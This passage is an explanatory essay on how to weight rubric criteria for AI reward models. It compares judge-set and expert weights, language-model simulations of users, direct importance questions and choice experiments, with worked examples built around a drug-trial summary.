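These gains are larger than the differences in pairwise agreement would suggest, at least for the two Qwen2.5 models. However, GPT-4.1 both set the ICW weights and judged the final responses. If it overrates some kind of requirement, ICW trains models to satisfy that requirement, and GPT-4.1 then gives them higher scores for doing so. When Gunjal and colleagues tested removing the importance labels, they scored responses against physicians' criteria, and the labels brought no benefit. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the judge explains their different results, but a test of ICW with human judges would be more convincing.

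### When experts and models disagree

The argument for judge-assigned weights assumes that capable readers of the same request will roughly agree on what matters. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* offers some evidence on this from 60 rubrics with weights set by human experts. Half are for professional tasks and half for technical tasks that an AI agent carries out on the command line. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential to its task. A criterion's rating runs from −1 if no panellist considers it essential to +1 if all do.

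The paper's "expert panel" consisted of personas that the language model GPT-5.5 made up for each task and then played. For a task on emergency cardiac care, they included a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist. So the comparison is between human experts and a language model.

The experts' weights agreed only weakly with the panel's ratings. In 12 rubrics the panel rated every criterion the same, so there was no order to compare. In the other 48, the average rank correlation was 0.195. It was negative in 10 of those, meaning that the experts tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential. The experts' weights were also spread so thinly that, on average, a response could fail one criterion that most of the panel considered essential, meet all the others and keep 95% of the score.

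These figures don't show which weights were wrong. The model invented the personas from the task description alone, while the experts may have known which mistakes cause trouble in practice. The experts and the model may also have understood the weights differently. An expert could reasonably give few points to an essential step that almost everyone gets right, because it separates good work from bad less often than a harder step does. Either way, a developer who swaps one set of weights for the other should expect a substantially different reward.

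Some of the disagreement may be about facts missing from the request. The woman's request doesn't reveal whether her father gives up on long texts, or whether he was once a nurse and would find plain language patronising. ICW handles such gaps by instructing the model not to guess at human preferences. This keeps the model from inventing priorities, but the weights can then reflect only what is in the request.

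### Models in the role of users

Another option is to have the model simulate users. Market researchers have tried this with conjoint analysis, a family of methods in which people judge whole options that differ on several attributes, and a statistical model infers how much each attribute matters to them. If simulated users made the same trade-offs as real ones, a developer could show them pairs of responses and estimate weights without surveying real users.

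*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for this purpose. It repeated six published political studies on topics such as immigration, housing and climate agreements, replacing each human respondent with a simulated one that had the same demographic profile and saw the same options. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, simulated the respondents.

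All five models reproduced how often people had chosen options with each attribute level. This is a weak test, because the simulated respondents saw the same options as the people did, and the design largely fixes how often each level can appear among the chosen ones. The models also usually got right whether an attribute made people more or less likely to choose an option, but they were much worse at estimating the size of the effect. The typical error often exceeded five percentage points, about the size of the median effect in well-known studies of this kind. No model passed the test for predicting individual choices, and estimates for subgroups were less reliable than those for the whole sample. Switching models often changed an estimate by more than sampling error would.

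Predicting the direction of an effect doesn't help set a rubric's weights, because the rubric's author already knows the direction and a weight expresses only size. Hung and colleagues add that the models may have read about the original studies in training, so their results could overstate how well simulation works on a new question. But they chose affordable models over the most advanced ones, and newer models may do better.

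Some evidence suggests that AI models can estimate how much people value each feature of a product. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023) had GPT-3.5 choose between products and used its choices to calculate willingness to pay for each feature. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026), the estimates for laptop storage and memory were 64% to 90% of what people would pay. The estimate for a built-in projector, which is rare in real laptops, was about three times too high. Further training on human survey data greatly reduced that error, and the later GPT-4o came close to the human figure without such training. The training did not bring similar improvements for new product categories or for differences between groups of customers. Brand and colleagues recommend using models to supplement human studies, not to replace them.

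Other studies find similar errors in size. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models choices that a travel assistant might face and calculated how much the models were implicitly willing to pay. The amounts were generally higher than human benchmarks, and changes to the prompt could shift them. A developer who estimated weights this way would get numbers that depend on the prompt as well as the preference.

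*Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models against a 2010 experiment on purchases of Korean instant noodles. The data were never public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The models reproduced the differences between the 12 promotional offers reasonably well, but not how much people varied, especially in the number of packets they bought. So a model can describe an average customer fairly well and still misrepresent most actual customers.

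More information about each person might solve this problem. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built "digital twins" of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors, using up to 1,000 posts and comments from each. They found 163 cases in which a member had compared two versions of a feature, such as two types of screen, and stated a preference. They then had the member's twin predict each preference from earlier posts only. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.73%, but its count of 149 correct predictions out of 163 gives 91.4%.

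Either figure is far better than guessing, but each comparison involved a single feature. Predicting which screen type someone prefers doesn't show how much resolution that person would give up to get it. Xuan and colleagues estimated such trade-offs from 3,200 choices the twins made between whole monitors. Screen type came out as most important, with 32.9% of the total, followed by resolution with 29.2%. Xuan and colleagues did not ask the forum members to make the same choices, so nobody knows whether these percentages are right. Tigre and Souto cite a less encouraging result, in which twins built from at least 500 earlier survey answers per person gave responses that correlated at only 0.20 with those of the people they represented.

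They also distinguish two errors that need different remedies. A simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of people, which a developer can correct by giving some of them more weight, if the panel includes enough of each kind. The simulated people may also answer differently from real people with the same characteristics. Changing the mix can't fix this second error, and measuring it requires answers from real people.

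Adding simulated answers to a small human survey does not solve the problem either. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, combined 50 real answers about COVID-19 vaccines with growing numbers of generated ones. Adding more generated answers did not reduce the error in the estimated preferences, and with most models it increased the error. They got better results by having people and a model answer some of the same questions, learning how the two sets of answers differed, and using that to correct the model's answers to the remaining questions. This reduced the human data they needed by 24.9% to 79.8%, but learning the correction still requires some answers from real people.

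## The case for asking users directly how much each requirement matters

The woman who wants the drug-trial summary knows things she left out of her request, such as how much her father will read. A language model or a physician can only guess at them. Asking her also takes little time. Chrzan and Golovashkina (2006), in *An empirical test of six stated importance measures*, found that the median restaurant customer needed 38 seconds to rate the importance of ten aspects of a meal out.

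Users are the authority on what they want. If a user asks for a summary of a medicine for her father, and would rather omit a side effect than have a summary he won't finish, an expert who ranks the side effect higher misjudges what she wants. But she isn't an authority on the medicine, and may give the side effects little weight because she doesn't know that one of them is dangerous.

### Four ways to ask

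The most familiar format is the importance rating, in which the person rates each requirement separately, for example from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("critically important"). In a ranking, the person puts the requirements in order. This shows that the dose matters more than the word limit but not by how much, so the developer has to choose a formula that turns ranks into weights. In a third format, the person divides 100 points among the requirements, so giving more points to the dose leaves fewer for the others.

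In these three formats, the person decides for herself what failing a requirement would look like, whereas in swing weighting the questioner describes each failure. The questioner asks the woman to imagine a summary that fails all four criteria: the dose is ten times too high, the side effects are missing, five clinical terms appear, and the text is 300 words long. She picks the failure she would most like to fix and gives that improvement 100 points. She then scores the other improvements against it, so one worth half as much gets 50. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights.

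Suppose she answers as follows. The last row repeats the swing questions with a summary of 900 words instead of 300.

| | Dose | Side effects | No jargon | Length | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Swing points, 300 words | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Swing points, 900 words | 100 | 40 | 30 | 90 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

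With her ratings as weights, Response B beats Response A even though B gets the dose wrong, because the 4 and 3 she gave jargon and length add up to more than the 5 she gave the dose. She can't tell from the question that her lower ratings could together outweigh her highest one.

Swing weighting puts A ahead when the long summary has 300 words and B ahead when it has 900. Her priorities are the same in both cases, but the 900-word summary is a much worse failure. The questioner can also check her points by asking whether she would rather fix the dose alone or both the jargon and the length, which is the trade-off between A and B. If her answer contradicts her points, she can revise them.

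This only works if people respond to the size of the failure they are asked to imagine. Earlier experiments on ranges showed that they respond too little, even to swing questions. If the woman raised length from 20 points to 50 instead of 90, A would still win. According to *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, this error is larger when people state ratios directly than when a regression derives the weights from their judgments.

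### How the formats compare

Chrzan and Golovashkina tested six formats for asking how much something matters on 1,284 restaurant customers. Each customer used two of the formats to say how much ten aspects of eating out mattered, then rated one restaurant chain on those aspects and overall. For each format, the researchers computed the same kind of weighted sum as a rubric reward. They multiplied the importance a customer gave each aspect by the customer's rating of the chain on it, and added the ten products. They then correlated the totals with customers' overall satisfaction.

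| Format | Median time in seconds | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 38 | 0.30 |
| Sorting into categories of fixed size | 75 | 0.61 |
| Typing "I" more times for more important aspects | 79 | 0.26 |
| Scoring against one aspect fixed at 50 | 82 | 0.55 |
| Dividing 100 points | 88.5 | 0.60 |
| Picking the most and least important of four, ten times | 171 | 0.62 |

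The three best formats force people to put some aspects below others. They did as well as a statistical model fitted to the satisfaction scores, which reached 0.60. Ratings predicted satisfaction worse than leaving importance out of the sum altogether. The main problem is that people can call everything important. Customers chose "very important" or higher for 81% of the ratings, and 8% of customers gave all ten aspects the same rating. The scale is also part of the problem, since a 4 doesn't mean twice as important as a 2. Rescaling the answers statistically raised the correlation for ratings to 0.48.

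Forced trade-offs also have limits. About 8% of customers split their 100 points evenly, which also gives the developer no information about priorities, and Chrzan and Golovashkina cite a warning that the format may not work well with more than ten items. Many rubrics are longer than that. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011) addresses the length problem by asking people to divide points between two attributes at a time, with a program choosing the next pair based on their earlier answers. This method predicted people's later choices better than an adaptive form of conjoint analysis, both for cameras described on 12 attributes and for laptops described on 14. So good direct questions can predict choices better than weights inferred from judgments of whole products.

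Ratings do have one advantage over points. Bottomley, Doyle and Green found in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (2000) that the two formats give very different patterns of weights and that ratings were more reliable. This is compatible with the restaurant results. Someone who calls everything important will probably do so again next week, but those ratings can still be a poor guide to trade-offs.

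Researchers disagree about how closely the formats' results match. Chrzan and Golovashkina cite *Assessing Attribute Importance* (Jaccard, Brinberg and Ackerman, 1986) as evidence that different methods give different results, and Ittersum and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their review of ten methods. In the restaurant survey, however, the average importances from any two formats correlated at 0.87 or more. All six formats ranked the taste of the food first and cleanliness second or third.

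That agreement is less reassuring for a reward than it sounds, because averages over some 430 people hide individual errors, and the woman's rubric depends on one person's answers. A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the weights are. Taste was 1.5 times as important as a prompt greeting according to the ratings, 5.5 times according to the 100 points, and 38 times according to the choices of most and least important. A developer who knows only that taste matters more could pick any of these ratios, which lead to very different trade-offs.

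### Splitting a requirement raises its weight

Equal weights give a requirement more influence when the author splits it into several criteria. Asking people for the weights only partly corrects this, because they don't reduce each part's share enough. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, which the researchers broke down into three, four, five or six attributes. The more detailed objectives got significantly more weight under several weighting techniques. *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (1993) surveys studies of this and other influences on the weights people give.

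*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that this happens because people start by giving every item an equal share, then adjust towards what they really want but stop too early. Suppose the woman's true weights are those from the earlier example, 0.5 for the dose, 0.2 each for side effects and jargon, and 0.1 for length, and that she adjusts only halfway. With four criteria, she starts by giving each one 25 of 100 points and ends up giving side effects 22.5. If the rubric lists nausea, headache and dizziness separately, there are six criteria and she starts by giving each one 16.7 points, so side effects start with 50 points in total and end with 35.

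Stopping halfway can change the winner even when no requirement is split into several criteria. In the rubric with four criteria, she gives 37.5 points to the dose and a combined 40 to jargon and length. B then wins, although her true weights favour A. The same paper develops a model that estimates such biases and corrects for them. A simpler precaution is to ask about each requirement once and let the developer divide its weight among the criteria that check it.

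### How well people know their own priorities

A more basic objection is that people may not know what drives their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and mostly give plausible guesses when asked to explain them. If they are right, the woman would be describing what she thinks should matter in a summary, but her reaction to an actual summary might depend on something else.

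*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge than this predicts. People made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted models to the choices and correlated each person's fitted weights with their reported ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

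About half the people in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. Morris and colleagues also paid strangers to look at all of a person's choices and estimate that person's weights. The strangers' average correlations were lower than people's own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. A language model that assigns weights from the request alone has less information than these strangers, who had seen 100 choices.

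Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, compared how well stated and inferred weights predicted new choices. People made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical houses, and then divided 100 points among six attributes to show what had guided them. The next day they chose again from new sets. Their stated weights predicted 81.5% of the new choices, and weights inferred from the first day's choices predicted 83.6%, compared with 33% for guessing. The predictions from stated weights also relied partly on people's choices, which the researchers used to work out which sizes or commuting times each person preferred.

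People's stated weights correlated at only about 0.5 with the weights estimated from their choices. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from the difficulty of estimating anyone's weights from 14 choices rather than poor self-knowledge. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, the correlation rose only to between 0.59 and 0.65.

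These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The researchers named the attributes and showed each option's score on every one, and people described their weights just after choosing. The woman would have to state her weights before seeing any summary, and the summary wouldn't come with scores.

### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested stated priorities under conditions closer to the woman's. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated from 0 to 100 how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them. A typical item read "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Each person then held about six conversations. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening prompt, and the person rated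 every answer from 1 to 100, which gave 29,347 rated responses.

The importance ratings were close together, as usual, with averages of 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for fluency. Chen and colleagues therefore converted them to relative priorities by subtracting each person's average from their seven ratings and dividing by the standard deviation.

Some people rate generously, and some prompts are hard to answer well. To remove such differences, the study compares only responses that the same person rated for the same prompt. In simplified notation, its model is

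rating = a + Σ (bₖ + gₖpₖ)xₖ + m + d + error

where a is a constant for the conversation, which absorbs everything its responses have in common. xₖ measures how strongly a response shows attribute k compared with the other responses to the prompt, and pₖ is the person's stated priority for that attribute. The terms m and d allow for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. The weight a person puts on attribute k is bₖ + gₖpₖ, so if people reward what they say they value, gₖ should be positive.

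The result depends on how xₖ is measured. Chen and colleagues tried three ways, shown here for "factual and informative":

| Measure of the attribute | What it uses | Average g over seven attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.09, not significant |
| Combined text measure | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict how factual people find a response | 0.42 |
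| Reputation of the model | How factual other participants found responses from the same model | 0.93 |

People who put factuality above other attributes favoured models that others found factual, but not responses with more names and numbers. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the models' reputation for a different attribute, the average fell to −0.06, so the match was specific to the attribute. Still, 0.93 rating points is small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst responses to a prompt.

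Length had the strongest association with ratings of any text feature, but the survey had no question about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for similarity to the prompt, the text measure of helpfulness. Phrases that urge caution had almost no association with ratings. People may have rated longer answers higher because they contained more of what they needed, rather than for their length itself. When people later compared two responses from the same model, the figure for length fell to 1.84. The responses were also short by today's standards, with a median of 57 words, and about one in eight broke off mid-sentence because of a length cap.

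People's written comments predicted how much weight they put on length, but the relative priorities they had stated over the seven attributes did not. Chen and colleagues searched the optional written feedback from each conversation for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, by 0.68 rating points for each standard deviation in how often they had asked. Most of them probably still preferred longer answers, only less strongly. The search found about a fifth of the requests that a human reader would have found, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Oddly, requests had no detectable link with the weight on length in the same conversation.

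### Three explanations for the mismatch

Stated priorities predicted higher ratings for models with the matching reputation. This counts against poor self-knowledge as the reason they failed to predict the weights on text measures, because poor self-knowledge should have made them fail with every measure. The results on homes and films also count against it, at least for attributes that people can see and name.

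The result of 0.09 may instead mainly reflect poor text measures. Capitalised words, a crude sign of factuality, had almost no association with how factual people found a response, and cautionary phrases had almost none with how safe people found it. Length was more closely associated with perceived factuality than capitalised words were.

This is probably part of the answer, but some details don't fit. Freedom from defects such as broken-off sentences did track how fluent people found a response, and phrases such as "on the other hand" tracked the range of viewpoints they perceived. Yet people who prioritized these attributes did not detectably reward those features more. The clearest sign that stated priorities matched what people rewarded was for helpfulness, even though its text measure barely tracked perceptions. The estimates for single attributes are imprecise, so this isn't decisive.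 Averaging could also explain some of the reputation measure's success, because it removes noise that remains in any measure of a single response. Chen and colleagues added the comparison of the three measures after writing their analysis plan and treat it as exploratory.

The weights also vary with context. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations on topics the person chose, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. Similarity to the prompt counted for less when the topic was controversial. No single set of priorities could match weights that change from one request to the next, which may be why adding stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions of which responses individual people would prefer.

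Chen and colleagues mention a similar result from creative writing. In that study, 60 readers described what they liked to read and then chose between 100 pairs of texts. Their descriptions were of limited use in modelling their choices.

### Asking about one request

A defender of direct questions can reply that the PRISM survey measured the wrong thing, because people rated what they want from AI models in general, before they had written a prompt. Someone can value creativity in general and want none of it in a summary of a drug trial. General priorities failed to predict the weights for one request, but that is little evidence about the answers people would give if asked about that request. Because the weights depend on context, there is reason to ask about the specific request.

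The wording should then be as concrete as the criteria. "How important is conciseness to you?" invites a high rating. A better question is: "The summary can stay under 200 words if it leaves out two mild side effects, or it can list them all in 300 words. Which would you prefer?" It names properties that the woman can see in a response, states the size of each failure and makes her give something up. Chen and colleagues also recommend direct questions about length and other observable properties, provided that developers test the answers against later choices. Their evidence is indirect, because the people in PRISM commented on length without being asked.

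The reply also rules out the easiest way of asking, a settings page that each user fills in once. If priorities depend on the request, somebody has to answer for every request. Answering for the 130,000 instructions in the checklist study from the previous section would take about 3,200 hours at the pace at which the restaurant customers divided 100 points among ten items. Many training requests also come from old conversation logs, whose writers the developer can no longer reach. Anyone who answered for them would be guessing at their priorities, as an AI judge does.

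Developers could save time by asking only when the answer would change which response is better. Responses A and B both list the side effects, so developers don't need to ask how much that requirement matters. They only need to ask whether the user would rather have the right dose or a short text in plain language.

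## How choice experiments infer weights from trade-offs

A developer can show people Response A and Response B and ask which they would rather have, without asking how important each requirement is. Anyone who picks A gives up plain language and brevity to get the right dose, so the choice is a trade-off, which is what a reward weight has to represent.

A single choice shows which side of a trade-off someone prefers, but not how strongly. In a choice experiment, people choose many times between options a researcher has designed, and a statistical model finds the weights that best explain their choices, so nobody has to put a number on a priority. Inferring weights this way should help most when people react to an actual summary differently from how they expected. The gain may be small, though. In Cash and Oppenheimer's experiment on houses, inferred weights predicted new choices only about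 two percentage points better than stated ones.

### Ratings, choices and best-worst questions

The method began as a theory about rankings. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits its additive form to Debreu in 1960 and to Luce and Tukey in 1964. Suppose a person ranks every possible combination of some features. If the ranking obeys certain rules, each feature can be given a number so that combinations with higher totals rank higher. One rule is that someone who prefers a short summary to a long one when the dose is right must also prefer the short one when the dose is wrong.

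Green and Rao brought the idea to marketing in 1971, where it became conjoint analysis. In a typical rating-based study, people score a selection of whole products, and a regression estimates each feature's part-worth, the amount it adds to the score. The woman might rate eight summaries from 1 to 10.

Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, object that this approach lacks a theory of behaviour. People's rankings generally break at least one of the rules, and the original theory doesn't allow for error. Ratings also don't translate easily into choices. A summary that scores 8 might be chosen over one that scores 7 nine times in ten, or only six times in ten.

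Louviere and colleagues prefer discrete choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between designed options. The theory comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who studied choices between two options in 1927, and the economist Daniel McFadden, who extended it to larger sets in work including *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Louviere helped combine it with experimental designs in the early 1980s. Marketing researchers call the result choice-based conjoint, and Orme's *A short history of conjoint analysis* treats it as a newer conjoint method. The name matters less to a developer than the data, because pairwise agreement also tests choices between responses.

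Best-worst scaling gets more out of each question by asking for the worst option as well as the best. If there are four options, naming the best settles three of the six possible comparisons, and naming the worst as well settles five. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, describe three versions:

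- In the object case, people see a list of requirements and pick the most and least important. The restaurant customers did this in the format that took 171 seconds. The list doesn't describe any failures, so people again have to imagine them.
- In the profile case, people see one option in full, such as a summary with the right dose and five clinical terms, and pick its best and worst feature.
- In the multiprofile case, people pick the best and worst of three or more whole options, as in a choice experiment with an extra question.

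The simplest analysis counts how often people picked an item as best and subtracts how often they picked it as worst. Mühlbacher and colleagues warn that these scores rank items but don't give the rate at which people would trade one for another. A developer who wants weights therefore needs a model of choice.

### Designing the comparisons

The researcher first chooses the attributes, here the four requirements, and the levels each can take. Levels need to be as specific as the failures in a swing question. For example, the dose might be correct or ten times too high, and the length might be 180 or 300 words.

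Mühlbacher and colleagues recommend attributes that people care about, find realistic and are willing to trade. People might not be willing to trade away a correct dose. If everyone always picks the summary with the right dose, the experiment shows that the dose outweighs everything else on offer but not by how much, and the estimate of its part-worth grows without limit. People might accept a smaller error, such as a dose 10% too high, in exchange for other improvements, but the resulting part-worth would be the value of avoiding that smaller error.

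Four requirements with two levels each allow 16 different summaries, and a rubric of twenty criteria allows more than a million. Researchers therefore use a fraction of the combinations. Here is half of the 16, with 1 for a criterion that the summary meets:

| Summary | Dose | Side effects | No jargon | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
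| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four summaries meet each criterion, and a summary that meets one is no more or less likely to meet another. For instance, of the four with the right dose, two list the side effects and two don't. Long summaries in the table are also no more likely than short ones to list the side effects, whereas length and content often go together in ordinary responses, such as those in PRISM.

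With only half the combinations, a researcher can't tell some interactions between criteria apart. Whenever a summary in the table gets the same result on the dose and the side effects, it gets different results on jargon and length. So if a list of side effects helped only when the dose was right, the data would look the same as if the effect of jargon depended on length. Louviere and colleagues criticise most published conjoint studies for using designs that assume values add up and can't test whether they do. A weighted-sum reward makes the same assumption, so when there are only four criteria it is worth using all 16 summaries to check it.

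The eight summaries form 28 pairs. In 12 of these, one summary meets everything the other does and more, so the question mainly tests whether people are paying attention. The other 16 pairs are trade-offs. Larger designs need software. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes a program that tries changing one level at a time and keeps the changes that make the estimates more precise overall. The program allows at most six attributes, because people tire quickly beyond that. With a longer rubric, each question can vary only some of the criteria.

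### From choices to part-worths

The standard analysis assumes that each response has a value, or utility, for the person choosing, and that the researcher can explain only part of it:

Uᵣ = Vᵣ + εᵣ, with Vᵣ = Σ βₖxᵣₖ

Here xᵣₖ is 1 if response r meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and βₖ is the part-worth of that criterion. The term εᵣ covers everything else, such as a phrase the woman happens to like or a moment of inattention. She picks the response with the higher U. The researcher can't observe εᵣ, so the model predicts only the probability of each choice.

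That probability depends on how ε is distributed. If its values are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a slightly lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

This is the logit formula. Luce first derived it in 1959 from assumptions about the probabilities themselves, according to the textbook chapter *Logit* (2009). McFadden later proved that the formula implies this distribution.

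Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = V_A − V_B, so the share of people who choose each response reveals the difference in value. Suppose 100 people who want this kind of summary answer each of the following questions, all of them pairs from the table above:

| First summary meets only | Second summary meets only | Share choosing the first | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Side effects | 77% | D − S = 1.2 |
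| Side effects | No jargon | 50% | S − J = 0 |
| Dose | Length | 83% | D − L = 1.6 |
| Dose | Side effects, no jargon, length | 50% | D − (S + J + L) = 0 |

From the first three rows, S and J are both D − 1.2, and L is D − 1.6, so the three add up to 3D − 4. From the last row, this sum also equals D. So D is 2.0, S and J are 0.8 each, and L is 0.4.

Without the last row, the data would determine only the differences between part-worths. Adding 1 to each part-worth would leave the first three answers unchanged, but the dose would then be worth 3.0 and jargon and length together 3.2, so most people would choose Response B over Response A. The eight combinations missing from the design table can't show the ratios between part-worths either, because all their trade-offs are between summaries that meet two criteria each.

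Real answers don't fit together so neatly, and there are usually more questions than part-worths. Researchers then use maximum likelihood, the method in the lecture notes *Discrete Choice Modeling*. Let yₙ be 1 if the person picks the first summary in choice n and 0 otherwise, and let Pₙ be the probability the model gives to that pick. A computer searches for the part-worths that maximise

log L = Σ [yₙ log Pₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − Pₙ)]

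A choice that the model predicted with 69% probability adds −0.37 to the log-likelihood, while the opposite choice, predicted at 31%, adds −1.17. The best part-worths make the observed choices most probable. The basic model gives everyone the same part-worths, but other versions let them vary by person.

The fitted model can also predict choices that nobody made in the experiment. Response A is not among the eight summaries, but its value is 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8. Response B is summary 8, with a value of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that 69% of people would choose A.

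Part-worths have no fixed unit, because the model measures them relative to the size of the random term. If the same people were tired and their choices twice as noisy, the part-worths would fall to 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and only 60% would choose A, but the ratios between the part-worths would stay the same. Louviere and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw part-worths between groups. They also report tests of whether people make the same trade-offs in a survey as in real life. If people do, the two sets of part-worths should be proportional, even when real choices are noisier. A 1990 study of travel between Dutch cities could not reject proportionality, and dozens of later tests have often found it to be a close approximation.

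### Relative importance

To turn part-worths into shares, researchers take the range of each attribute, the difference between its best and worst level, and divide it by the sum of all the ranges:

Iₖ = rangeₖ / Σ rangeⱼ

In the drug-trial example, the ranges equal the part-worths, which add up to 4.0. The shares are 50% for the dose, 20% each for side effects and jargon, and 10% for length. These match the unequal weights given at the start, which were arbitrary at that point.

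Brauner used the same formula in a small study of robots that help people at home. Each of the 55 participants made eight choices between two AI-generated pictures of robots, which differed on four attributes with three levels each. Medium-sized robots had a part-worth of 0.83, large ones −0.34 and small ones −0.48, which gives size a range of 1.31. The four ranges add up to 3.20, so size was the most important attribute, at 41%. How the robot moves accounted for 28.5%, and the room and the design style for about 15% each.

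That 41% share, like a swing weight, applies only to the levels people saw in the study. If Brauner had shown only small and large robots and the part-worths had stayed the same, the range for size would have been 0.14, or about 7% of the total. People would have liked medium-sized robots just as much, but the experiment wouldn't have measured that preference.

### How many choices it takes

Each choice adds a little information about a part-worth, but only if the two options differ on that attribute. The amount is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first option. It is greatest, at 0.25, when the choice could go either way, and close to zero when nearly everyone would answer the same. If the attributes vary independently across the pairs, the standard error of a part-worth is roughly

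SE = 1 / √(N × d × p(1 − p))

where N is the number of choices, d is the share of pairs that differ on the attribute, and p(1 − p) is an average over those pairs.

Suppose half the pairs differ on the dose and p(1 − p) averages 0.2. With 200 choices, the standard error is 1/√20, or about 0.22. The dose's part-worth of 2.0 is clearly above zero, but the 0.4 for length is slightly less than two standard errors above it. With 10 choices, the standard error is 1.0. By the same approximation, the standard error of the dose's 50% share is about 6 percentage points after 200 choices and 25 after 10. Ten choices from the woman might therefore show that she cares about the dose, but little else.

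She is unlikely to make 200 choices. Reading two summaries of around 225 words each takes about two minutes, so 200 of them would take more than six hours. Researchers usually pool many people's answers instead, which gives average weights rather than hers.

Published rules of thumb assume such pooling. A rule by Johnson and Orme, quoted in *Preferences for postpartum pelvic floor muscle rehabilitation among pregnant women*, requires more than 500c/(t × a) people, where c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t the number of questions per person and a the number of options per question. With two levels, ten questions and two options, the minimum is about 50 people, or 500 choices, which would reduce the standard error to 0.14. According to *Patient Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Cervical Cancer Prevention in Zambia*, a larger sample of 300 to 400 people per group has been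 recommended because simulations showed that precision improves quickly up to about 150 observations and levels off near 300. According to *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), studying one product usually takes hundreds of respondents, thousands of dollars and several weeks.

Adaptive questions can reduce the number of choices needed. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the part-worths and looks for a question whose answer it can't yet predict. With the part-worths above, 96% of people would choose a summary that meets every requirement except the length limit over one that meets only the length limit. A choice between the right dose alone and the other three requirements together would split people evenly and yield more than six times as much information.

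In ten of the possible kinds of trade-off among the four requirements, the more popular side wins at most 69% of the time. About 90 choices spread evenly over those ten would measure the dose's share as precisely as 200 choices spread over the 16 trade-offs in the half-fraction. This assumes that the program already knows the part-worths well enough to find those ten. In practice, it has to start from a guess, perhaps the average of earlier users, and an early mistaken answer can lead it to ask less useful questions. So adaptive questions might halve the number of choices needed, but ten choices still wouldn't be enough for reliable individual weights.

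### Running the experiment on model responses

The design table contains only ones and zeros, but people need summaries to read, which a language model can write. Brauner's platform, GenerativeConjoint, gives a model a general instruction about content and style, along with the list of levels that a text should have, and the model writes a short description, typically three to five sentences long. The researcher can add hints for the model that participants don't see. For the drug trial, the instruction would be to summarize the report for a lay reader, and the list might specify a dose ten times too high, all the side effects, no clinical terms and 180 words.

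Most choice experiments show people a table of levels instead of a text. Tables make comparison easy, but Brauner notes that they may lead people to judge each attribute separately, or to look at only one or two of them. A full text is closer to what users see, but it can hide failures. The woman can't tell from a summary that its dose is wrong, so she would need to see the correct dose next to it. Otherwise the part-worth for the dose might be close to zero only because nobody noticed the error.

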